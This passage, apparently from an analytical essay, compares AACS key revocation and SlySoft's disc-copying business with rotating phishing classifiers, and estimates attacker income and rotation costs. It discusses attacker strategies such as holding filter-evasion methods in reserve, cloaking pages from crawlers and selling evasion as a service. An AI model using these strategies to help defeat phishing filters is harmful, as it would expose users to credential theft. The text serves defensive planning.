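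Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) reported that by 16 January 2007, websites claimed to have title keys for about 50 discs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon. It argued that even an attacker who wanted to hurt the studios as much as possible should limit what they published. The Los Angeles Times' *Cracking HD DVD* (2007) expressed doubt that the studios would hold back from fixing the breaks.

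The authority did revoke the keys, but this is a poor test of the theory because the attackers had already carried out the threat that was supposed to restrain the authority. In February, someone had published a processing key, a number derived from device keys, that helped open every disc released up to then.

### The first revocation

On 16 April 2007, the authority announced that it had revoked the keys of two software disc players, WinDVD and PowerDVD. Users could download updates with new keys. In Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), Felten pointed out that if the updates changed only the keys, attackers could repeat their earlier analysis exactly. The programs also needed a new structure, and he thought this was why the response had taken months. This is the same distinction as between a take and a morph. A reader disagreed about the delay, arguing that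 commercial tools could restructure a program quickly and that the time had been spent coordinating studios, software makers and disc factories. Either kind of delay lengthens the defender's shortest possible rotation period.

Felten guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract the new keys. He added that if attackers could react within a few weeks, the authority would gain little by revoking the old ones.

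The first discs with the new protection were due in shops on 22 May. On 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its AnyDVD software to copy them. On 23 May, an anonymous reader of the Princeton blog posted the new processing key in a comment, 37 days after the revocation announcement but only one day after the discs went on sale.

Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explains how SlySoft could be ready before the release. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player, kept this secret, and waited until the authority had revoked all the other compromised keys. The authority could revoke SlySoft's key too, but its contracts required it to give player makers 90 days' notice. Even with better contracts, making and shipping new discs would take at least several weeks. An attacker with several keys in reserve could release them one at a time and stay ahead of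 the revocations.

Later rounds went much the same way. Princeton CITP's *Slysoft Commercializes Next-Gen DVD Circumvention* reports that the studios were changing keys every 90 days and that popular tools could still open all four generations of discs. In 2008, one new version of the protection lasted five days and another less than a day. According to a public forum, two others released that autumn were broken about six months later, but SlySoft may have broken them sooner.

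A reserve would be just as useful against a classifier. Suppose a phisher finds two unrelated ways past a filter and uses only one. The maker sees that attack and trains the next version to stop it. If the second method still works, the phisher has a working attack on the day of release. The break delay for that version is zero, and the phisher spends nothing more because the method was already found. No rotation period would deter this attacker until the reserve ran out, unless the maker's changes also blocked methods it had never seen.

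A fixed replacement schedule removes one reason for the attacker to hold back. If the maker replaces a model only after noticing an attack, the attacker gains by keeping the attack small or rare. But if a replacement is coming on Friday anyway, the attacker has reason to use an attack that won't survive the replacement as much as possible before then. Rotation may therefore make attacks more intense while they last, which would raise both A and D.

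### When a break becomes a product

SlySoft also shows how a market for breaks can develop. Earlier breaks of AACS came mostly from people collaborating publicly on the Doom9 forum, whereas SlySoft worked in private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More DRM woes* (2007). About a week after news of the first processing key, SlySoft was advertising a version of AnyDVD that even people with no technical knowledge could use, according to Digital Trends' *SlySoft Takes AnyDVD HD Retail*. Those buyers did not need to learn how AACS works, so they never incurred E.

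Some of the demand came from people who had bought their discs legally. Princeton CITP notes that AACS would not work with many existing monitors, including every monitor in Felten's laboratory, and that customers with these monitors had a good reason to buy a program that ignored the restrictions. A phishing filter creates much less demand of this kind, though the owner of a harmless site that it keeps blocking might pay to get past it.

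Selling a break gives the defender a chance to study it. The authority could buy AnyDVD and find out which player's keys it used. One reader of Princeton CITP proposed doing this without taking the program apart, by making a test disc that works with only half of all the keys, seeing whether AnyDVD can open it, and repeatedly halving the remaining set. Another reader put the number of possible sets of keys at two billion, which would take about 31 test discs. The maker of a phishing filter could likewise buy an evasion service, submit its own pages and train the next version on what the service returned.

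Like the defender, the seller has to keep others from extracting its secrets. If AnyDVD contained the secrets needed to open discs, a competitor could extract them and sell a cheaper copy. A reader of Princeton CITP had heard that newer versions of AnyDVD contacted SlySoft's server once for each recent disc, which would keep the secrets from customers. Someone selling evasion attacks could do the same by altering pages that customers upload and sending them back. Competitors would then have to develop their own break, and the seller could keep charging for every version.

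### Satellite television

Metzger (2007) says in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that revocation had worked better for satellite television. A broadcaster that revokes a key loses almost nothing, because the only content it has to protect is the signal on its way to the viewer. It has a continuing relationship with its paying customers and can send them new hardware that is hard to break quickly. People with unauthorised decoders need a constant supply of new keys, since they can't go back and receive last month's programmes.

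A film studio has none of these advantages. An old key still opens every disc already sold, as well as those waiting in warehouses, and many players can't reliably get updates. Metzger argued that if attackers released one key every couple of months, they would barely hurt satellite broadcasters but would effectively destroy AACS. Another member of the list objected that nobody could yet buy an easy tool for copying the discs. Metzger replied that this was probably because the market was still small. In fact, SlySoft was already selling such a tool.

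A client-side classifier is much closer to satellite television. It judges pages or files as they arrive, so a new version that stops the old attack protects every later input, and the maker has no stock to recall or write off. No backlog of unprotected content builds up while an attacker waits, so Felten's L has no counterpart and his 25% doesn't apply to classifiers. The maker can also send an update in hours, whereas the studios needed months. The poor record of AACS is therefore weak evidence against rotating a classifier, except where attackers hold other methods in reserve.

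The disc problem remains for phones that have not installed the new version. Stolen information can also outlast the attack that obtained it. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) describes attackers using stolen accounts to phish other people in the same organisation. Rotation may stop the original page on Friday, but a password stolen on Thursday can still earn the attacker money, so A has to include everything that a day's thefts will eventually earn.

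### What phishers gain from evading a filter

The $200 a day in the running example is an assumption, and there is little evidence for a better figure. One way to estimate it is from visits. If a phishing page draws 1,000 visitors a day, 2% of them give up a password, and the phisher earns $10 per password, the page brings in $200 a day. All three numbers vary enormously between campaigns.

A should include only the income that the break adds. Suppose a phisher would earn $200 a day if no filter existed. At the 14% detection rate that Pourmohamad and colleagues reported, Chrome's filter would reduce that by an average of $28, so a break would be worth $28 a day. Recovering $500 would then take about 18 days, rather than the 2.5 days it would take if the full $200 counted. Against a filter that stops 91.4% of phishing pages, the rate that Saha Roy and Nilizadeh reported for their extension,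 a break would be worth about $183 a day and pay for itself in under three days.

Estimates of how long phishing attacks last are almost as hard to use, and some are far longer than the ten minutes that Bawa, Lim and Lu gave as an upper limit for the average malicious site. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains registered by the phishers themselves were detected a median of 16.3 days after registration. For those that imitated the US Postal Service, the median was 1.4 days. Phishers may register a domain well before they use it, so these figures probably overstate how long the pages were active. The 86-day median for hijacked domains is even less informative, because the legitimate owners registered them before the attacks began.

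Phishers can also keep a page useful for longer by cloaking it (showing a harmless page to security crawlers and the real one to victims), according to slides for a SecWeb talk that summarise an experiment called PhishFarm. The experiment found that blocklists did not respond fast enough to prevent abuse.

A break can outlast a single page, however, because a phisher who knows how to get past the current filter can use the same method on a hundred pages in turn. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) grouped suspicious emails into campaigns and found that most ended within a day or lasted more than 100 days. At $200 a day, a one-day campaign would not recover the $500 cost of a break, so an attacker who planned only one such campaign would have no reason to make the break, however rarely the defender rotated. Rotation matters for attackers who run long campaigns or many short ones.

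Some of these attackers operate for years. The German university study followed one group of related attacks from 2020 to 2023. In the running example, a first break costs $39,500 more than a later one, or about $36 a day spread over three years. To keep out a newcomer who expected to last that long, the defender would have to rotate about every 5.5 days, at a cost of $9,100 a day. A newcomer who planned to stay only one year would have to recover about $108 a day of that extra cost, so rotating every 9.8 days, at $5,100 a day, would be enough.

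Income is also very unequal across campaigns, if victim counts are a fair proxy for it. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Sunrise to Sunset* that a small group of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. Their data covered more than 4.8 million people who had visited phishing sites, according to Infosec Institute's *Phishing attack timeline*, so "victim" doesn't necessarily mean someone who lost money.

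An average value of A can therefore mislead a defender. Suppose 100 phishers work separately and earn a total of $20,000 a day, an average of $200 each, but ten of them take 89% of it. Each of the ten earns $1,780 a day and recovers the $500 cost of a break in under seven hours. The other 90 earn about $24 a day each and need more than 20 days to recover it. A new version every three weeks would drive out the 90, but they account for only 11% of the income and perhaps a similar share of the harm. To deter the ten who do most of the damage, the defender would have to rotate versions about every 2.3 days, only slightly less often than for 50 phishers who share a break.
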